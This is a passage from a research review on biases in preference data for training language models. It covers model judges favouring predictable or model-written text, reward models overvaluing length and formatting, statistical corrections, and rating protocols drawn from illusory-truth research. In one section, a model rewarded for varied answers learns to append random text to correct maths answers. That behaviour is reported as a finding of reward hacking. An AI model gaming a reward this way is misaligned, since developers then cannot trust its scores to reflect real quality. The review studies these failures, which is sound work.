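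The first evidence came from research on a different bias, the tendency of model judges to favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of eight models with the votes of Chatbot Arena's users. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for another model's, a 52-point gap that was the largest among the eight models. One user, for example, asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began with a statement that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's started with the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 chose its own.

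A gap like this can arise without bias. Voters chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so it was probably the better one most of the time, and some of the votes against it were probably mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs and voters choose wrongly in 10%. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4's answers but only half of the votes against them, a gap of 49 points. Judges may also vote unreliably on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allows for this and finds that only 51% of the examples of self-preference from earlier studies remain statistically significant.

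Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to predictability rather than authorship. They measured predictability by perplexity, exp(−average log-likelihood per token), which is lower for more predictable text. They could calculate it for six of the judges, but not for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did, as did several Llama models in a follow-up test. In four of the six, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

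A model's own answers are, on average, more predictable to it than other models' answers are. If self-preference comes from this predictability, a judge will give the same advantage to another model's answer that is equally predictable. A developer could then stop judges from scoring their own answers and still have the bias.

Wataoka and colleagues measured predictability by each judge's own probabilities, so their results show only that judges respond more than people do to text the judges find predictable. People may respond just as strongly to text that feels familiar to them.

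Predictability also seems to affect model judges' scores for qualities that have little to do with it. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) had two models score sentences describing a set of data, and checked whether the models gave likelier sentences higher scores than people did. For GPT-3.5, the correlation between a sentence's likelihood and how far the model's score exceeded the human score was 0.43 for relevance but only 0.26 for fluency. The likelihoods came from a Llama 2 model because GPT-3.5 did not provide its own. This pattern resembles the halo effect in human raters.

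### How much predictability explains

Later studies agree that predictability matters to judges but disagree about how much of self-preference it explains. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of that share. In the study, four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, judged one another's answers. Each family's answers did better with the judge from the same family than with the other three judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

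Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from their own model family as to each token of an answer from another family. An answer's odds of winning were about 35% higher with a same-family judge, but only about 12% higher after the researchers adjusted for this gap in probability. The adjustment doesn't prove that predictability caused the advantage, since related models may share other habits that correlate with predictability.

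*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with similarly predictable outputs from other models. The judges' self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 for programming problems and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability could therefore explain nearly all of the bias on health questions but leave much of it unexplained on programming problems. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that a multilingual judge's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in those preferences. The judge also tended to prefer English answers to equally predictable Chinese ones.

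*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge who wrote a text can also change the score the judge gives it. Predictability cannot explain this effect, because the words stay the same. In the study's blind test, the judges' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers controlled for quality and each judge's strictness.

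### Stories that a judge finds original

A preference for predictable text should do the most harm in creative writing. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 115 people scored the stories from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

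People rated the human and AI stories about equally original, at 3.13 and 3.18. The model judge gave every AI story a 5 for originality and the human stories an average of 4.68. It scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities in the study, while people did so reliably on only two, authenticity and elaboration. The judge also tended to give more predictable stories higher originality scores, while people's ratings rose only weakly with predictability.

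Some of the judge's pattern may come from comparing AI stories with human ones. If the AI stories were more predictable, a judge that scored them higher for any reason would seem to favor predictability. Among the AI stories alone, higher scores went very weakly with less predictable text, though the judge gave so many perfect scores that they varied little. The comparison with people is also rough, because each story received about two human ratings and 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in translation.

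### Following judges through training

A model judge's preferences might come from the same training that makes its own writing less varied. If so, a model that learned to write more originally would not earn higher scores from a judge with that training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, Olmo 2 and Zephyr. They used the model from each stage of training, from base model to finished assistant, both to write stories and to judge them.

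As expected, the trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models did. The researchers measured how surprising each story was, per token, to the other family's base model. The trained Olmo models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising than their base model's.

To measure taste, they showed each judge 200 pairs of stories by the other family and recorded the probability it gave to each choice, averaged over both display orders. They then fitted the formula

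p = a + b · (difference in surprise) + c · (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of choosing a particular story. If b is negative, the judge prefers predictable stories. The table reverses the sign, so a positive number is the advantage, in percentage points, of a story that is one natural-log unit per token more predictable. The other columns show how often each judge chose a story over a copy with its words in random order:

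| Judge | Advantage of the predictable story, asked which is "better" | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 base | 5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| Olmo 2 SFT | 4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| Olmo 2 DPO | 6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| Olmo 2 final | 6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

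The stories in an average pair differed by much less than one unit. For the Olmo judges the difference was about 0.4, so the predictable story's advantage grew by only about half a point between the base and final judges. No judge's preference grew by an estimated one point or more, but these estimates are uncertain because there were only ten writing prompts. The 95% upper bound on the growth is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most, so the data can't rule out that the Olmo base judge's small preference doubled.

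This result does not contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who studied finished judges. A judge could prefer predictable text before any preference training because it learned to predict text. The Olmo base judge is consistent with this explanation, giving the more predictable story in an average pair an advantage of about 2.3 points, but the Zephyr base judge is not.

### Why "more creative" failed as a question

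The scrambled stories tested whether a model could judge stories at all. A model that cannot judge them still gives a probability for each choice, and if it learned to judge during training, its improvement could be mistaken for a growing bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore required a judge to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time before relying on its preferences.

Every judge passed when asked which story was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models passed and every trained model failed. Most of the trained models tended to choose whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it associated "creative" with "unusual". Putting the question in the model's usual chat format did not help, but changing "more creative" to "better" did.

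If a developer asked one of these models to reward creativity, it might reward nonsense, which would be a worse problem than a preference for predictable text. Even when asked which story was better, a modest check, the judges preferred a story that answered the prompt to one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

### The missing set of equally good stories

The competence check cannot fix a weakness in the main experiment, which paired stories from two different training stages. Stories from later stages were more predictable, so a judge that liked them for their polish would seem to like predictability. When Nik Khah and Bahreini adjusted for training stage, some preferences changed direction, so they drew no conclusion about which kind of story the judges really preferred.

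The two researchers tried to solve this by making pairs of stories from a single model. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but the stories got worse. In a blind reading, the researchers scored four of these stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and gave all four ordinary stories a 5. One of the weaker stories contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. In the four pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2.

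The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs they read, so a judge that did the same might have been picking the better story. They therefore never showed these pairs to a judge. Predictability is also hard to separate from quality in the HelpSteer estimate for human raters.

### A taste that models share

Judges could also favour text by language models in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models wrote their own description of each item, and the same five models then chose between items described by a person and by a model. Research assistants made the same kind of choice for the descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's description:

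| Items | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The human figures are only a rough baseline, because they come from six people per type of item.

Every model judged every model's text, so the choices can also be used to test whether models prefer their own writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed about 21,800 of them. For products, models chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). To test whether chance could explain this advantage, he matched judges to writers in all 120 possible ways, each time counting the matched judge as the writer's "own". The advantage was at least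 as large in 17 of them.

The study would have detected a 5-point advantage 97% of the time, but it could easily have missed a 2- or 3-point advantage. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, at least 41 points more often than people did. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his calculations use the original study's public data.

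The small advantage here is compatible with the family effect of 3.4 to 8.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found. Their judges compared two models' answers, so a general preference for model-written text would cancel out and leave only the differences between families. When the alternative is human writing, this shared preference is much larger than any preference a judge has for its own text.

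Models trained on similar data should find similar text predictable, so predictability could give them similar preferences. But neither study measured how predictable the descriptions were. The models may instead have preferred how the descriptions were organized or which features they emphasized.

For training, which text the judges prefer matters more than why they prefer it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judges' choices give GPT-4's product descriptions a score 2.09 higher than the human-written ones, while people's choices give them a score 0.58 lower. A developer who replaced these people with these judges and optimized strongly would train a model toward the style that people liked less. For papers and films, people and judges had the same preference, so the judges would only exaggerate it. Using several different models as judges would not help, because they share the preference.

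### What changes when a model replaces a rater

Model judges also prefer predictable answers, probably more strongly than people do. We can't tell whether this preference comes from human labels, because learning to predict text could also produce it. Some things that make text feel easy to people should not affect model judges. A judge that receives only the words of an answer can't be influenced by a clear typeface, and one that starts each comparison afresh can't favor a phrase because it appeared in an earlier comparison.

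Model judges also add their own biases, including a preference for model-written text where people do not share it and a strong dependence on the order of the answers. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the researchers swapped the two answers. Random inconsistency cannot explain this, because if a judge chose an answer with the same probability p each time, its verdicts would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the order bias, but it turns every reversed verdict into a tie and so discards information.

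The choice of judge also matters. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that model judges have quite different preferences from one another, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide its particular biases.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The judges that Nik Khah and Bahreini followed through training had 7 billion parameters, and the five models in the product study date from 2024 or earlier. A current large model that reasons before giving a verdict would probably not mistake scrambled words for a creative story. But passing that test would not rule out a preference for predictable text, since the small judges also passed when asked which story was better.

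Researchers can test current judges even when a company does not release its model's probabilities, because they can use an open base model to measure how predictable each story is. They still need stories that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest getting these stories from a stronger model or from human writers whose stories people have already rated.

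## Correcting the labels and the reward model

Replacing human raters with model judges would exchange one set of biases for another. Developers who keep human raters can change the rating task, or collect ratings as usual and correct for the bias afterwards. Most of these later corrections either add training pairs that reduce a feature's effect on the reward model's score, or estimate how much the feature adds to the score and subtract that amount.

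### Editing one feature at a time

A developer first has to find out what the reward model overvalues. Long answers often contain more information, so a reward model that prefers them may be right. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated such effects by editing answers to change only one feature at a time.

The researchers tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, because any rewriting can introduce other changes. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were technical.

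The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. The models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time and the version with jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred these versions 33.7% and 20.9% of the time. But the models and people both chose lists about 90% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing between two answers at random would average 75%. The real judges, who could also declare a tie, scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. No reward model could reliably match votes this close to random.

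The comparison also can't reveal a bias that people and reward models share, because it uses people's choices as the standard. People's dislike of added jargon is what we would expect if they favour easy text, but it is also a reasonable preference for clarity.

### Retraining on pairs in which the edited answer loses

The reward models seem to have exaggerated patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

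To counter this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. In the new pair, the original chosen answer still wins, so the reward model learns that the feature doesn't rescue a worse answer. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for lists and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

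| Feature | Preference for the edited answer | Disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

After retraining, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The confidence intervals may be too wide, because they treat the results before and after retraining as independent samples when both come from the same pairs.

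The correction went too far for lists and sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less. The new pairs all penalized these features, which pushed the reward models below the human level. One alternative is to pair two versions of the same answer and label each as preferred as often as people chose it. For length, the longer version would win 33.7% of the time, which corresponds to a score 0.68 lower than the shorter version's under the Bradley–Terry model.

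Retraining had little effect on overall accuracy. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, stayed about the same after each correction and fell by about 0.9% when Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected length, jargon and vagueness together. RewardBench is a coarse measure, though, and they did not train a language model with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown whether its answers would improve.

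### How little biased data it takes

A small number of pairs can also create a bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, a paper presented at the ACL 2025 conference, started with about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed examples containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the preferred one had the formatting. To test the resulting reward models, they used 200 pairs that again differed only in format:

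| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to raise the win rate for lists by 20 points, and about 500 raised the rate for bold text by 30. These pairs probably had so much influence because format was the only difference that could explain their labels. In ordinary data, responses with lists also differ in content, so a similar number of pairs would probably have less effect.

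Zhang, Xiong and colleagues concluded that filtering the data does not fully remove a format bias, because the reward model still scored bold text higher 57.5% of the time. This is weak evidence, since the test used 200 pairs and so has a margin of error of about seven points. Their stronger objection is that filtering discards a lot of training data and leaves a less capable reward model.

The bias also carried over to the language model. When the researchers used the biased reward models to label pairs for DPO, the trained model used bold text and lists even more than before.

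*What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that suggests edits to a user's image. A reward model trained on users' clicks scored the padded version of a suggestion higher in all ten pairs tested. Training on that reward alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters without adding content. To counter this, the developers added a separate reward for suitable length, which allows longer suggestions when they have to name an object or part of the image.

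### Controlling for length and style by regression

Regression can remove a feature's estimated effect from existing comparisons. AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat models, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline model's answers. The judge favours long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it write more. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted the judge's choices with the formula

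ln(odds that the model wins) = model term + φ · tanh(d/s) + prompt term

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less once the difference is large. The prompt term accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

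Before the length correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate was 22.9% when the model was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so a closer match would mean only that the judge had favored length more than they do.

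The correction created a new way to cheat, in which a developer could shorten a model's answers to prompts it handled badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's corrected score. Dubois and colleagues therefore limited the size of φ.

Chatbot Arena's organizers applied the same idea to human votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Their formula is

ln(odds of A over B) = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

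where s is a model's score and the z terms are scaled differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The ranking then uses only the s values.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other features had coefficients of 0.031 or less. If each feature was scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. When the organizers left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, apparently because answers with lists tend to be longer and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. An unmeasured feature, such as ease of reading, could distort these coefficients in the same way.

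The table shows how some models' ranks changed:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These changes don't prove that Grok-2 mini won its votes through style alone. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute some of the improvement to length and remove it from the model's score.

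Arena, as the site is now called, still uses style control and publishes rankings with and without it for text, images, search and documents. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats: a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

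Style control changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on those votes still trains on the voters' preference for length. Adding style features to a reward model doesn't necessarily remove this bias either. Oprea and Bâra gave reward models features for length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, which made them better at predicting raters' choices. But these features remained part of the score, so the reward models could still reward length. To correct the bias, a developer has to estimate a feature's effect and then leave it out of the score. If raters are biased, the corrected reward model should predict their choices slightly less well.

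### Subtracting typicality from the reward

A developer could try to correct for typicality in the same way. In the earlier formula, the bias adds α · ln π₀(y) to an answer's score. Suppose the developer estimates α as a and subtracts a · ln π₀(y) from the score of every answer. The optimum of preference training becomes

π*(y) = π₀(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + (α − a)/β

If the estimate is right, the correction makes γ equal to 1 for any value of β. This removes the sharpening, so equally good answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. The correction does not restore variety lost during SFT or prevent strong optimization from magnifying other small preferences.

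An estimate that is too low leaves some sharpening. If the estimate is too high, γ falls below 1 and the correction favours unlikely answers. If it is too high by more than β, γ is negative, and the trained model gives the least likely of several equally good answers most often.

Using the wrong units would be enough to cause this. The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 is a weight on the average log-likelihood per token. If a developer applied it to the total log-likelihood of a 20-token joke with β = 0.1, γ would be about −4.4. Among the four equally good jokes, the one that the reference model tells 10% of the time would rise to about 95%.

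Even in the right units, the estimate may be too high, because it may include raters' legitimate preferences. Take the earlier example in which the reference model writes conventional jokes half the time and strange ones the other half, with conventional jokes 0.6 units per token more predictable. The table shows the share of conventional jokes after training with β = 0.1, for three possible values of the real bias:

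| Real weight of the bias | No correction | After subtracting 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.37 | 90% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 3% |

If the typicality bias is as strong as estimated, the correction restores the even split between conventional and unconventional jokes. If raters have no such bias, the correction nearly eliminates conventional jokes, even though they are as good as the unconventional ones.

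The same correction can remove the reward for real quality. Suppose raters choose a clear answer over a garbled one 76% of the time, only because it is clear, and the garbled answer is 2 units per token less predictable. The clear answer then scores 1.14 higher, and the correction subtracts exactly that difference (0.57 × 2). If 5% of the reference model's answers were garbled, ordinary training with β = 0.1 would remove nearly all of them, but training with the corrected reward would leave them at 5%.

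It is also hard to estimate α while training a reward model. Arena's regression gives each model a single score, which can't change with the length of a particular answer. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its ordinary score can learn to reward predictability even if the developer adds a separate term for it. The labels alone don't determine how much of the effect belongs to each term. The developer would need a separate estimate of α, for example from pairs of answers edited to differ only in predictability.

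### The nearest test

No published study appears to have trained a language model on a human-preference reward after subtracting an estimated typicality term from it. In the nearest test, *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and subtracted a multiple of each answer's log-likelihood under the base model from that answer's reward.

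Subtracting the term improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle with many correct solutions, but worsened them on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with fewer. Adding it had the opposite effect. An automatic check has no bias toward typical text to cancel, so the researchers used the term to reward less likely answers. This helped on Countdown, where many unusual answers were correct, and hurt on MATH500, where most were wrong.

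Gai and colleagues' method subtracts the term from the reward for correct answers, to encourage variety among them, and adds it for incorrect ones. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on both kinds of task, by up to 6.7%. To do the same for poems, a developer would need a way to identify good ones without relying on raters who may favour typical text.

Rewarding unusual text can lead a model to produce nonsense. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for correct final answers to school mathematics problems and for varied responses. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. Multiplying the reward for variety by the response's similarity to the prompt did not help, because the model added random text superficially related to the question. The problem did not occur when a reward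 model scored the whole response. But this protection could disappear if subtracting typicality also cancels the reward model's penalty for nonsense.

### What a correction cannot reach

These methods and the penalty for agreeing with false claims all need a feature that the developer can name, measure and separate from quality.

Correcting some biases can leave others untouched or make them worse. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several biases, which did not include formatting. The model's preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Arena's first style controls similarly left out tone. When Arena later added controls for emoji and positive or negative tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

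Tone is hard to separate from quality, even though it is easy to identify. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. A correction that penalized harshness would penalize the model for doing what these users asked.

Typicality is easy to measure but hard to separate from quality. Correcting the labels may not be enough, because some of the bias may come from the reward model's own pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to more common English words. This was true of all ten models tested with a prompt about the "best" thing, and of seven with a prompt about the "worst". The researchers accounted for positive words being more common, and suggest that the base model's knowledge of word frequency may carry over into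 the reward.

Familiarity is harder to correct than typicality, because it depends on what each rater has read and a developer can't measure it from the text alone.

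## Rating protocols that may reduce the bias

Developers can change the rating task so that fluency and familiarity influence raters' choices less. No published study appears to have randomly assigned raters of model answers to different protocols and measured whether their preference for fluent or familiar text fell. The best evidence comes from laboratory attempts to reduce the truth effect and from studies that examined rating tasks for other purposes.

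### Checking facts before giving a score

Raters could judge whether an answer's claims are true before they score the whole answer. This should make them search their memory, which they may not do when a claim reads easily.

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested this idea in four experiments with about 360 participants, using false statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard." Participants first rated some statements either for how interesting they were or for how true they were. They then rated the truth of those statements and of new ones. In the last two experiments, a final quiz showed which of the facts each person knew. The table shows how much repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements, on a scale from 1 to 6:

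| Final rating | Fact known to the participant? | Rated interest first | Rated truth first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Immediately | No | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Two days later | Yes | +0.20 | −0.09 |
| Two days later | No | +0.14 | +0.17 |

Rating truth first removed the effect for facts people knew (the small negative values could be due to chance) but made no difference for facts they did not know. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) found that the method also reduces the effect for news headlines.

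The pooled results of Ye and colleagues are more encouraging. The effect nearly disappeared when people had first judged whether the statements were true, even though most of the statements were obscure. Perhaps people in some of those studies remembered their first rating and repeated it. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings.

Ratings of model answers also provide some evidence that judging errors separately helps. Hosking and colleagues' error checkers gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than other raters' scores did. But the error checkers also had instructions to look facts up, which may have caused the improvement instead.

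The main drawback is the time it takes. In the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues, truth ratings took 5.63 seconds on average and interest ratings took 4.09. At that speed, a rater would need nearly two minutes to judge an answer with 20 claims from memory, and much longer to look anything up. The method also does little for poems and stories, which contain few claims to check.

### Warning raters about ease

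With almost no extra time or money, researchers can warn raters that easy-to-read or familiar text can seem better than it is, and ask them to allow for this.

In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) explained the truth effect to half of their participants and asked them to prevent it. In their first experiment, the warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In the second, they recruited many more people and added reminders and questions to check that participants had understood. This time, the warning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

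Calio (2019), in *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion*, tested whether an incentive would make people more accurate by offering €30 each to the ten most accurate of 167 participants. Repetition still raised belief on average. The effect, in units of its standard deviation across participants, was 0.27 with a warning and 0.57 without one. If individual effects follow a normal curve, repetition raised belief for about 61% of participants who were warned and 72% of those who weren't.

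To find out what the warning changed, Calio fitted a model with three probabilities. A person accepts a repeated statement because it is easy to process with probability f. Otherwise, they know whether it is true with probability k, and if they don't know, they guess "true" with probability g. For a false statement, this gives

P(accepted when new) = (1 − k)g

P(accepted when repeated) = f + (1 − f)(1 − k)g

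The effect of repetition is the difference between the two, which simplifies to f · (1 − (1 − k)g). The warning lowered f, people's reliance on ease, but had no detectable effect on k, their retrieval of knowledge, or on g. It also hardly reduced the effect of repetition for difficult false statements, where raters would need the most help.

A simpler warning can work if people see it before they read the statements. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that the truth effect was more than twice as large when participants weren't warned beforehand that some statements would be false. The difference lasted for at least three to six days. The same warning had no detectable influence when participants saw it only after reading the statements. Nadarevic and Aßfalg also gave their warning after the first reading, but it described the truth effect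 itself, which may be why it could still help.

These experiments all concern repetition. The closest test of polished wording is *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000), which compared rhyming sayings such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" with non-rhyming versions that meant the same, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". People judged the rhyming versions to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour, but this advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned them to separate a saying's content from its poetic qualities.

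A warning about smooth prose could lead raters to mark down an explanation for being clear. Nadarevic and Aßfalg found no evidence that people overcorrected for repetition, but clarity is harder to discount correctly because it is often a real merit.

### Pay, time and hard-to-read fonts

Giving raters more reason to be accurate may not reduce the bias. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two experiments in which a $1 bonus did not reduce the truth effect, even when the researchers repeatedly reminded participants of the bonus. In a 1994 experiment that Calio reviews, telling people they would have to justify their ratings to a group of peers did not help either.

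More time probably helps only if raters can use it to check something, since the slower truth ratings did not reduce the truth effect for facts people did not know. Brashier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the truth effect was larger when people thought about how each statement related to their own lives than when they noted where it appeared on the screen.

Existing preference data can't show how much time raters need. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets usually lack records of raters' time on task, breaks and workload.

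Another idea was to make text harder to read so that people would think more carefully. In a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, people solved more trick math problems when the problems were in a hard-to-read font. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but had no effect on how many problems they solved. Developers therefore have little reason to make answers harder to read, which would also tire their raters.

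### Splitting answers and dividing the work

In the ConSiDERS framework, a set of recommendations for human evaluation, Elangovan and colleagues advise separating style from substance. For example, a rater can mark whether a summary contains each single fact on a list, instead of scoring its completeness from 1 to 5. A program then adds up the marks. This should limit the halo effect, because the rater makes many small decisions instead of forming one impression of a fluent text.

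Splitting an answer into single claims may not remove the bias, because a single claim can still be easy to read or familiar, and most experiments on the truth effect used single sentences. Developers could put every claim into the same plain wording, which would remove differences in polish but not in familiarity. They would then have to check that the rewording didn't make any claim sound more certain. Splitting also prevents raters from judging an answer's coherence, and an argument can fail even when every claim in it is true.

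Developers could also have different people judge truth and style, because one fault can affect how a rater judges an answer's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues found this effect with irrelevant answers. If the person judging truth sees only a list of the answer's claims, its organization and tone can't influence them. No study seems to have tested whether dividing the work this way reduces the preference for fluent text. The division requires at least two raters per answer, and developers have to decide how much truth and style should each count toward the reward, which raters would otherwise decide.

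For some requests, developers can measure how useful an answer is instead of asking raters. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Raters might similarly prefer the smoother of two explanations but learn more from the other. A short quiz after each explanation would measure how much they learned, but someone would have to write a quiz for every prompt.

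### Rating answers one at a time

Showing each rater only one answer would keep them from comparing how easy different answers are to read. This would reduce the bias only to the extent that people respond to relative fluency, and the attempt to replicate that effect failed.

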